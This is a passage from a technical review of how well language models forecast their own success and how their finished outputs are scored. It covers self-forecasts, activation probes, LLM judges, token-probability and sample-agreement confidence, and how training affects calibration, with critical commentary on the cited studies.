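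Every model's average forecast was higher than its actual success rate, but most models ranked the tasks better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.5. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently better on either measure. Among the Claude models, overconfidence shrank with each step up in general ability, and AUROC seemed to rise. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

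Reasoning models, which normally work through a problem in hidden text before replying, had to give their forecasts without that step. Otherwise they could have solved the task first and reported how it went instead of forecasting. The results therefore don't show how well these models forecast when they can think first.

### Nine contracts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For every offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers kept earlier offers and results in the conversation, and they told the model in its instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

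The researchers drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, replacing some tasks for two models released later. They listed all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each with random tasks of the right kind, so half of all offers were solvable. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, and so would declining every offer. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over nine offers.

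As with merging patches, the gain and loss are equal, so accepting makes money on average whenever the chance of success is above one half. Suppose a model believes it has an 80% chance on every offer. It expects to earn 80 − 20 = 60 cents each time, so accepting is rational given that belief. But only half of the tasks are solvable, so it earns nothing and misses the $4.50. GPT-4.1 behaved much like this. Its forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero.

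Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. This is possible because profit depends on where a model sets its cut-off, as well as on how it ranks the tasks. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, then

average profit per offer = ½ · (a − b)

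A model that accepts every task takes all of the solvable ones and all of the unsolvable ones, and its profit is zero. If it keeps the same ranking but raises its cut-off, so that it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per offer with the same AUROC. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer, mainly because they declined more often.

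These models' forecasts fell much less than their acceptance rates. All the models were risk-averse, in that they required better than even odds to accept an offer, so a modest drop in confidence could push many offers below the cut-off. No model fully corrected its forecasts. Even at the ninth offer, every model's average forecast was above 50%.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities. Their best evidence is that, at any given level of past profit, a single cut-off on the stated probability reproduces nearly all of a model's decisions. They also check whether the decisions fit a utility function u, a measure of how much the model values each level of profit w, that rises with profit. This second check is much weaker than it looks. At the cut-off c, accepting and declining are worth the same, so c · u(w+1) + (1 − c) · u(w−1)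 = u(w), which can be rearranged as

u(w+1) − u(w) = ((1 − c) / c) · (u(w) − u(w−1))

The fraction is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1. If one extra dollar counts as a gain, every extra dollar does, so no set of cut-offs in that range could fail the check. The finding shows only that the decisions were consistent with the forecasts, but that is enough to attribute much of the lost profit to the forecasts.

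The contracts also don't test whether a model knows its own particular strengths. All the models had solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so a forecaster only needed to know which tasks were hard for models in general. One model can estimate difficulty for others to some extent. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* by Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 predicted the benchmark scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from written descriptions of the tests, with an average error of about 15 points.

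### Forecasts from 2026 models

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on multi-step tasks that require running commands on a computer, such as repairing software or setting up a server. One of them, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest open-weight models (ones whose internal parameters anyone can download) on such tasks, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. Each forecast in this table is the model's actual success rate plus its reported overconfidence gap.

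| Model | Average forecast, TBLite | Actual success, TBLite | Average forecast, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Actual success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not by enough. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, but always forecasting its actual success rate there, 73%, would have been slightly more accurate, scoring 0.20 or better. Calculating that rate requires outcome labels, though.

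The accuracy of these forecasts varies by task. On one task, GLM-5.2 forecast a 96% chance of success and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded in only one. On another, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked two proprietary models for the same kind of forecast on shorter questions:

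| Questions | GPT-5.4: calibration error | GPT-5.4: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6: calibration error | Claude Sonnet 4.6: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Logic | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The calibration errors may make the models look worse than they are. Kale selected the questions so that neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set, and a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can be badly calibrated on such a mix. By AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix, Claude's forecasts ranked factual and logic questions better than GPT's did, but were no better than chance on mathematics.

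### Training a probe on the model's activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations at the end of the prompt can reflect everything before them, and they are available before the model writes its first word. A linear probe makes a prediction from these activations by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results.

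Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes to predict success on mathematics and programming problems. They first ran the model several times on each training problem q and recorded the share of correct answers, s(q). They also saved the activations h(q) from a single reading of the prompt. They then looked for the weights w that minimise

Σ (w · h(q) − s(q))² + α · ‖w‖²

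where the sum runs over the training problems. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise the training problems. The researchers tried different layers, token positions and values of α, and kept the combination that worked best on problems they had set aside. When the label was simply right or wrong, they used logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability.

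The success rate is a sensible target because a score given before a run can't reflect differences between attempts at the same problem, but measuring the rate takes many runs. The smaller models attempted each problem 50 times, so the 640 training problems from a set of American school competitions alone required 32,000 answers from each model.

For most of their tests, Lugoloobi and colleagues used right-or-wrong labels and compared the probe with two predictors that see only the text of the prompt. One uses word frequencies and the other uses length. This selection from their results gives the AUROC of each:

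| Model and task | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (low reasoning), programming | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

On mathematics, the probes predicted success much better than word frequencies did. On programming, word frequencies did nearly as well as the probes, and slightly better for the DeepSeek model. A high AUROC for a probe is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless the probe clearly beats a predictor that uses no information from the model.

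#### More reasoning, weaker forecasts?

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. The probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict at the prompt stage.

The average exaggerates the fall because it gives equal weight to three benchmarks, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. At the high setting the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC of 0.375 there depends on two failures. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the probe did as well at the high setting (0.86) as at the low one (0.85). But its AUROC did fall on the school competition problems, from 0.79 to 0.69 across 2,975 test problems.

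#### Difficulty for people and for models

The competition problems come with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results on the tests. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations, one set to predict these ratings and another to predict the model's own success rate. The probes predicted the difficulty ratings better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

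As GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the correlation between the human difficulty ratings and the difficulty the probe predicted for the model also fell, from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. At every setting, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. A team that wants to know where a model will fail should therefore collect that model's results rather than rely on how hard the tasks seem to people.

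#### Choosing a model for each problem

Forecasts from probes can also help to decide which model should handle a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two smaller models and the three settings of GPT-OSS. For each problem x, their router picks the option i with the highest value of

pᵢ(x) − λ · cᵢ

where pᵢ(x) is the predicted chance of success, cᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

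On MATH, GPT-OSS solved 92.0% of the problems for $40.00 when always run at its high setting. The router solved 92.1% for $12.56, a saving of 69%. Most of that saving doesn't require a probe, since using the medium setting for every problem would have solved 91.4% for $11.78. The fairer estimate is that the probes added 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for an extra 78 cents. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, one of the small models matched the best option's accuracy and cost less than the router did at the same accuracy.

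### Forecasting the maintainability of unwritten code

Code can pass its tests and still be hard to change later. *PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting this difficulty before the model writes any code. The method feeds activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt into a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe.

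The network predicts two numbers that software can calculate from finished code. The Code Smell Score runs from 0 to 10 and falls as an automatic checker finds more errors, warnings and style problems relative to the program's length. The Maintainability Index runs from 0 to 100 and falls as a program gets longer and has more branches. Across four open-weight models and 2,695 Python tasks, the predictions had average rank correlations of 0.57 with the Code Smell Score and 0.65 with the Maintainability Index. The same method was much worse at predicting functional correctness, with a correlation of 0.32 between the predicted and actual share of tests passed.

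Maintainability may be easier to predict partly because these scores measure simpler things. The index is

100 × (171 − 5.2 · ln(V) − 0.23 · B − 16.2 · ln(L)) / 171

where V measures the program's size and vocabulary, B counts its independent paths and L is its number of lines. Doubling both V and L lowers the index by almost 9 points, which is about as large as the method's average error of 8.1. A predictor could therefore do fairly well just by guessing how long the program will be. Wakamatsu and colleagues didn't check either score against the judgment of programmers who had to maintain the code.

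They also used the predictions to choose between models on 1,534 tasks that at least two models had solved, measuring success by a combination of the two scores. Choosing by predicted quality achieved 59.5% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. A predictor that used only the prompt text achieved 49.6%, so most of the benefit didn't require reading the models' activations. In this test the researchers already knew which models had produced working code, which nobody would know before a run.

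### Where probes fail to transfer

A probe trained on one collection of tasks usually does worse on another. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on nine collections of medical questions and five of reading comprehension questions.

| Where they tested the probe | Medical: AUROC | Reading: AUROC |
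|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Another collection of the same type | 0.56 | 0.71 |

A probe trained on one type of question and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.50 in one direction and 0.49 in the other, which is chance. Wrong labels may also have affected the medical results, because another small language model graded the answers against a reference.

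Training the probe on several collections at once helped. A probe trained on eight medical collections had an AUROC of 0.63 on the ninth, about the same as a probe trained on the ninth itself. Using only 250 of the 2,560 activations raised the AUROC to 0.69 with the best selection rule and to 0.68 with a random selection, so most of the gain came from giving the probe fewer activations to fit, and very little from choosing the right ones.

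Other probes also did not always transfer well to new datasets. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for the DeepSeek model on MATH, where its AUROC was 0.74. On GSM8K, another mathematics dataset, its AUROC fell to 0.52. They didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming. Kale found that predictors could transfer between datasets in the same subject, but not reliably between factual, logical and mathematical questions.

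Wakamatsu and colleagues trained their predictor on three programming benchmarks and tested it on a fourth. The correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.57 to 0.22 for the Code Smell Score and from 0.65 to 0.52 for the Maintainability Index. They say the method generalises, since 15 of 16 correlations for each score were still positive and statistically significant. But with over 1,000 tasks, even a correlation of 0.08 can be significant, and one of theirs was that low. The predicted values could also be far off. For one model on one benchmark, the average error in the predicted Maintainability Index rose from about 6 points to 42.

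### Asking or probing?

Kale compared the two methods on the same questions with five open-weight models. The last two rows of this table give Kale's results for factual, mathematical and logic questions, in that order.

| | Asking the model | Probing its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ordinary use of the model | The model's internal activations |
| Outcome labels needed | None | Hundreds or thousands for each model |
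| Cost of one forecast | Reading the prompt and writing a short reply | Reading the prompt and a tiny calculation |
| AUROC | 0.61, 0.59, 0.56 | Higher by 0.11, 0.05, 0.09 |
| Calibration error | About 0.33, 0.33, 0.38 | Lower by 0.18, 0.01, 0.20 |

AUROC is a fairer comparison than calibration because the probes could learn the base rate from training sets with the same mix of correct and wrong answers as the test sets, while the models were not given it when asked. This advantage probably explains part of the improvement in calibration. The probes' ranking was better in all three subjects, but the gain was modest. An AUROC of about 0.65 on logic or mathematics still means that a wrong answer ranks above a correct one in about a third of pairs.

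The companies behind proprietary models don't provide activations through their public interfaces, so outside users can only ask the model for a forecast. Where activations are available, a probe can make a forecast quickly. In tests by Wakamatsu and colleagues, reading a prompt and saving the activations took 146 milliseconds on average, and the prediction took a quarter of a millisecond. Collecting the labels to train the probe takes the most effort, since each label requires a full run and a judgment of the result. Anyone who switches models has to repeat this work, because each probe fits the activations of one particular model.

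Kale tried to reduce the need for labels by training a prompt-only predictor to imitate a probe that uses the finished answer. With 25 training examples, this predictor was better calibrated than an ordinary probe trained on 25 labels. But the probe it imitated had been trained on about 1,000 labelled answers, and for all five models, an ordinary probe trained on 500 labels was better calibrated than the predictor trained on 25 examples.

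## How are finished outputs scored, and how often are the scores right?

A finished output can be scored without outcome labels in four main ways. A language model can grade it, the model that wrote it can estimate the probability that it is correct, software can calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or the model can be run again to check whether it gives the same answer. These methods measure different things, and none measures correctness directly.

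### Grading by a language model

An LLM judge is given the original request, the output, the criteria and a scale, often with a description of what earns each grade. Developers may add graded examples, a correct answer or documents to check facts against, and may tell the judge to reason before it grades. The judge replies in a fixed format so that software can extract the grade, or combine the grades if there are several criteria, as in PEEM.

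A judge can grade one output at a time or pick the better of two. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 49 medical studies relied mainly on single grades. Grading ten outputs takes only ten calls, but the judge has to apply the same standard in each one. With pairwise choice, the judge only has to compare two outputs, but comparing every pair among ten takes 45 calls, or 90 if the evaluator runs each pair in both orders because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. The winner of a pair can also be wrong if the other answer is worse.

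A grade measures how well the output fits the criteria as the judge model interprets them. If the criterion is accuracy and the judge isn't given the correct answer and can't look things up, the grade depends on what the judge model learned in training. To test a judge's calibration, researchers also need a confidence score for each verdict.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The model can state it as a percentage, a rating or a phrase such as "very high".

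The model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of the reply, by writing what its training makes likely after this question and answer. It hasn't counted its past successes on similar questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the number is sensitive to how the request is phrased. They add that a number may be bad either because the model has no internal information that separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, or because it has that information but fails to express it.

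*ConfidenceBench* (2026) collected stated confidence from 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than a random guesser who reports the true odds. A little overconfidence is enough to score this badly. With four options, a guesser who always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.19, while a model that is right 75% of the time and always states 100% gets 0.25. Two models did better than the one human who took the test.

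### The probabilities of the words

A score can also come from the model's token probabilities. Xie and colleagues start with their product for an answer y of T tokens to a question x, which they call the raw confidence:

c(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π is the model's probability for a token given everything before it. In a classification task, the answer has to be one of a fixed set of labels Y, so they divide by the total for all the labels to get the normalised confidence:

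ĉ(y | x) = c(y | x) / Σ c(y′ | x), summed over every label y′ in Y

Suppose a model sorts two news articles into four categories and chooses "Business" for both, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Science and technology | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| World | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Sports | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Any other text | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Raw confidence in "Business" | 0.42 | 0.54 |
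| Normalised confidence in "Business" | 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.54 / 1.00 = 0.54 |

A label can take several tokens. For Article 1, "Science" might have a probability of 0.20 and the rest of the label 0.70, so the whole label has a probability of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The 0.40 for other text covers openings such as "This article is about", which don't indicate a category. Article 2 has the higher raw confidence, although its top two labels were almost equally probable. Normalising gives Article 1 the higher confidence because one of its labels was clearly more probable than the others.

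Across five open models and seven tasks, normalising raised the AUROC in 29 of 35 cases. The size of the gain depended on the model. For Gemma3 4B on yes/no questions about a passage, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.79, while GLM4 9B's average over all tasks hardly changed.

Free text has no list of labels to normalise over, and the product of its token probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.006. A common fix is to use the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.95 here. But this average can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the remaining token, a person's name, has 0.10, the mean is still 0.97.

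Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by turning the score into a classification. They show the model its own answer, ask "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and read the probabilities of the two possible replies without generating any more text:

ĉ = π(Yes) / (π(Yes) + π(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" has 0.18, the score is 0.80. The score measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No", so it is closer to a judgment of the answer than the probability of the answer's wording is.

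The likelihood of a sentence doesn't measure whether its claim is true. A sentence stating a popular misconception can be very likely because people have written it so often.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Another method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. The sampling has to be random, because otherwise the model would give nearly the same reply every time. Software or a second model then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The score is the share of samples in the largest group:

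confidence = (samples in the largest group) / (all samples)

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in seven of ten runs and Canberra in three, its answer is Sydney, with a score of 0.70. The score measures how stable the answer is, so a model that has learned something false can repeat it every time and score 1.

Drawing more samples takes more computation. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and, for most kinds of answer, used another language model to group them. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities. Lower temperatures make the likelier options even more likely, so at 0.7 a one-token choice with probabilities of 70% and 30% becomes about 77% and 23%.

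### Overconfident judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. They gave 14 judges the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each pair has one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. They measured confidence by asking for a number from 0 to 100, by repeating the judgment ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and, for eight of the judges, from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. This selection shows the calibration error for each method:

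| Judge | Correct verdicts | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten runs | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss, and its stated confidence was off by 39 points on average. For 9 of the 14 judges, agreement among ten runs was worse calibrated than stated confidence, which means these judges often repeated the same wrong verdict.

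High confidence from some judges was still useful. GPT-4.1's stated confidence was within 10 points of either end of the scale for 38% of pairs, and 83% of those verdicts were correct, compared with 63% overall. Mistral-Nemo's was in the same range for 89% of pairs, but only 20% of those verdicts were correct.

These errors are probably larger than in everyday use, because the benchmark's pairs were chosen to be hard to judge. The prompt also asked for the verdict and confidence before the explanation, so judges that don't reason before replying gave both before writing any reasoning. The three most accurate judges were all reasoning models.

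The lowest accuracies are also hard to interpret. Random choice would get half of the pairs right, and Tian and colleagues don't explain how a judge could get only 20% right. The scoring may have counted unstable or unusable verdicts as wrong, in which case part of the gap between confidence and accuracy would come from the scoring rule.

Combining judges helped, and it required no outcome labels. A majority vote was right on 80% of pairs, with a calibration error of 0.11. When one model, Qwen3-235B, read all the verdicts and explanations before deciding, accuracy reached 86% and calibration error fell to 0.06. GPT-4o in the same role stayed at 49.7% accuracy, so the method depends on having one good judge.

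### Scores that cluster at the extremes

Xie and colleagues found better results when models checked their own answers on ordinary benchmarks. They used normalised label probabilities for four classification tasks, and the yes/no question for school mathematics and two versions of a trivia test. The five models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, and their average calibration errors from 0.11 to 0.26.

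Every model had its largest calibration error, from 0.18 to 0.41, on trivia without supporting documents. Four of the five had their smallest on school mathematics, but this doesn't show that they were better at detecting mistakes there, because a model that gets most answers right can have a low calibration error just by giving every answer a high score. Qwen3 4B solved 92.5% of the mathematics problems, so giving every answer a score of 1 would have produced a calibration error of 0.075, close to its actual error of 0.069.

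The trivia scores were mostly close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues looked up documents for a question when Qwen3 4B's score fell below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.90 increased the share of questions with lookups from 25% to 31%, so 6% of answers scored in between. The remaining 69% of answers scored 0.90 or more, but the model got only 54% of the questions right, so at least a fifth of these high-scoring answers must have been wrong.

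### How training affects calibration

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which usually includes training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then training that rewards preferred answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this process on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose by about 5 points, but calibration got worse with every method. The table shows averages of their results:

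| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, base models | Calibration error, tuned models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four answer letters | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of replying "true" when shown an answer | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated phrase, such as "high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The errors in the last three rows are larger than they would be in normal use. The researchers asked for a confidence in all four options for each question, so only a quarter of the rated answers were correct. A model that gave every option 86% would have an error of 0.61. The two columns can still be compared fairly, and so can the last three rows, where stated percentages did worst. Part of the overconfidence comes from presenting an answer to the model as its own.

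Xie and colleagues attribute the effect of training to what each method rewards. Supervised fine-tuning, like the original training on text, penalises a model least when its probabilities match real frequencies. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, has no such optimum, so it can keep raising the probability of an output that is only slightly better than the alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has a similar effect.

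Their experiment supports only part of this explanation. They trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same data:

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.79 | 0.12 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but calibration error fell with both, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy. The starting model had already gone through GRPO, so the experiment can't show what GRPO does to a well-calibrated model. The good result for supervised fine-tuning came from training on the same seven tasks, including their yes/no self-checks, so the score was trained on labelled outcomes.

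Nakkiran and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by measuring agreement among samples for three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. The comparison covers only one model family, but it agrees with their wider results, in which nearly all base models giving short answers were well calibrated and many tuned models were overconfident.

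### Ratings of effort and ability

Stated confidence may be a poor score partly because confidence is the wrong thing to ask about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected self-ratings on 38 tasks in eight domains, from programming to understanding people. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. Ratings of emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the task was, added little.

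The headline gains are overstated. For each model, the researchers compared confidence with whichever of the seven ratings had the highest AUROC, and found average gains of 7 to 10 points. Because confidence is one of the seven, the best rating can't do worse than confidence and will often do better by chance. A stronger result is that adding effort to a statistical model that already included confidence usually improved predictions more than adding any other rating.

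They also compared these ratings with more elaborate ways of asking for confidence, on a smaller set of tasks. For the two open models, effort ratings had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83, much higher than those for confidence, even when the models reasoned step by step before stating it. GPT 5.2 mini's ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its confidence when it had to list four possible answers with a probability for each.

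Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings were the best calibrated. That claim is weaker because they had to rescale the ratings to treat them as probabilities. Effort ratings may match success rates better simply because they are less extreme than confidence ratings.

Effort ratings seem to reflect more than how the task looks. Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for prompt length, answer length, and outside ratings of difficulty. This doesn't establish that a model can observe its own processing, but the ratings can be useful either way.

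#### Rating the task before answering

In a pre-task version, models considered their confidence, effort or ability before answering and could then decline the question. The table shows the accuracy of the answers they chose to give on the hard tasks:

| Model | No declining allowed | Declining allowed, no rating | Confidence | Effort | Confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
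| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report substantial improvements across all models, but only Claude and DeepSeek improved much over considering confidence alone. Llama did slightly worse when it considered effort than when it considered confidence. Gemini and the open models gave more informative ratings when they considered effort or ability, but those ratings had little effect on whether they chose to answer. Having software apply a cut-off to the ratings might work better than leaving the decision to the model.

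### How often judges agree with medical experts

Medicine has unusually many comparisons between judges and experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies, 13 of which reported how often a judge and human experts gave the same verdict. The median was 83%, but the rate varied with the task:

| Task | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Scoring multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines (four judges combined) | 96% |
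| Rating the adequacy and safety of advice on lung cancer (three judges combined) | 90% |
| Checking 13,290 statements in summaries of hospital stays | 89% |
| Rating mental-health counselling | 73% |
| Matching biomedical terms, with four possible labels | 66% |

Judges generally did better on narrow questions with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones. The last row is an exception. Matching terms is a narrow task, but it requires fine distinctions between labels such as "broad" and "correct".

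Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. In one study, a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.59. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Agreement also depends on how many experts the judge has to match. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

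Small changes in the material can also lower a model's agreement with human annotators. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. High agreement on one set of outputs is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on another.

Experts don't always agree with one another either. In their review of 49 studies, Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documents and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. These ranges are only a rough guide because they combine different measures. Comparisons within a single benchmark are more reliable, and two medical benchmarks provide them. On MedHELM, agreement between a panel of judges and clinicians was 0.47, while agreement between clinicians was 0.43 on the same measure. On HealthBench, agreement between models and physicians was 0.57 to 0.71, and agreement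 between physicians was 0.57 to 0.73. On tasks like these, low agreement with an expert doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong.

### Recall, reasoning and open-ended writing

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why calibration differs between recall and reasoning. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a base model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by making that answer less likely on those questions. Training should find such easy improvements, but only if the model can estimate its likely answer before it starts writing.

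A model can predict its answer before it starts writing if the question is simple, such as the capital of France, but it usually can't for a long calculation, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. Researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of answer on school mathematics problems, the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

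Base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately but badly calibrated when they reasoned first, so the subject itself was not the problem. When they reasoned first, they were underconfident on the school problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. Tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

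Reasoning also makes it harder to score a model's outputs using a better-calibrated base model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this approach with five Qwen3 models and found that agreement among the reasoning model's own samples worked better on every dataset. This is probably because a base model's probabilities are unreliable for long reasoning that differs from what it would write itself.

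Researchers can also score an output by how much each reasoning step raises the probability of the final answer, as Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Less Data Approximates More*. Four experts reviewed the reasoning without seeing the scores, and the conclusions they judged poorly supported were concentrated where the probability had hardly risen. The reasoning could still be unsound when the probability rose a lot, so this score is better for flagging doubtful answers than for approving them.

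Self-ratings show a similar divide. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict on recall tasks than on tasks with several steps of reasoning. Ratings of confidence and ability were more often the best predictors for recall, and ratings of effort for reasoning. This makes sense, because a model either produces a fact or doesn't, however much work the question seems to take. But calibration on recall can still be poor, because it also depends on the training and the scoring method. The tuned models that Xie and colleagues tested had their worst calibration errors on trivia, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on the same trivia benchmark.

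In open-ended writing, two good summaries of the same report may share few sentences and select different facts, so the probability of one wording means little and repeated samples don't form clear groups. Low agreement may only show that the request allows many good answers. Correctness is also hard to define. A summary with nine true statements and one false one could count as wrong, as 90% correct, or as acceptable if the false statement is minor. The same confidence score has a different calibration error under each definition. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of calibration for this kind of writing.

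## Does seeing the finished work make the score more accurate?

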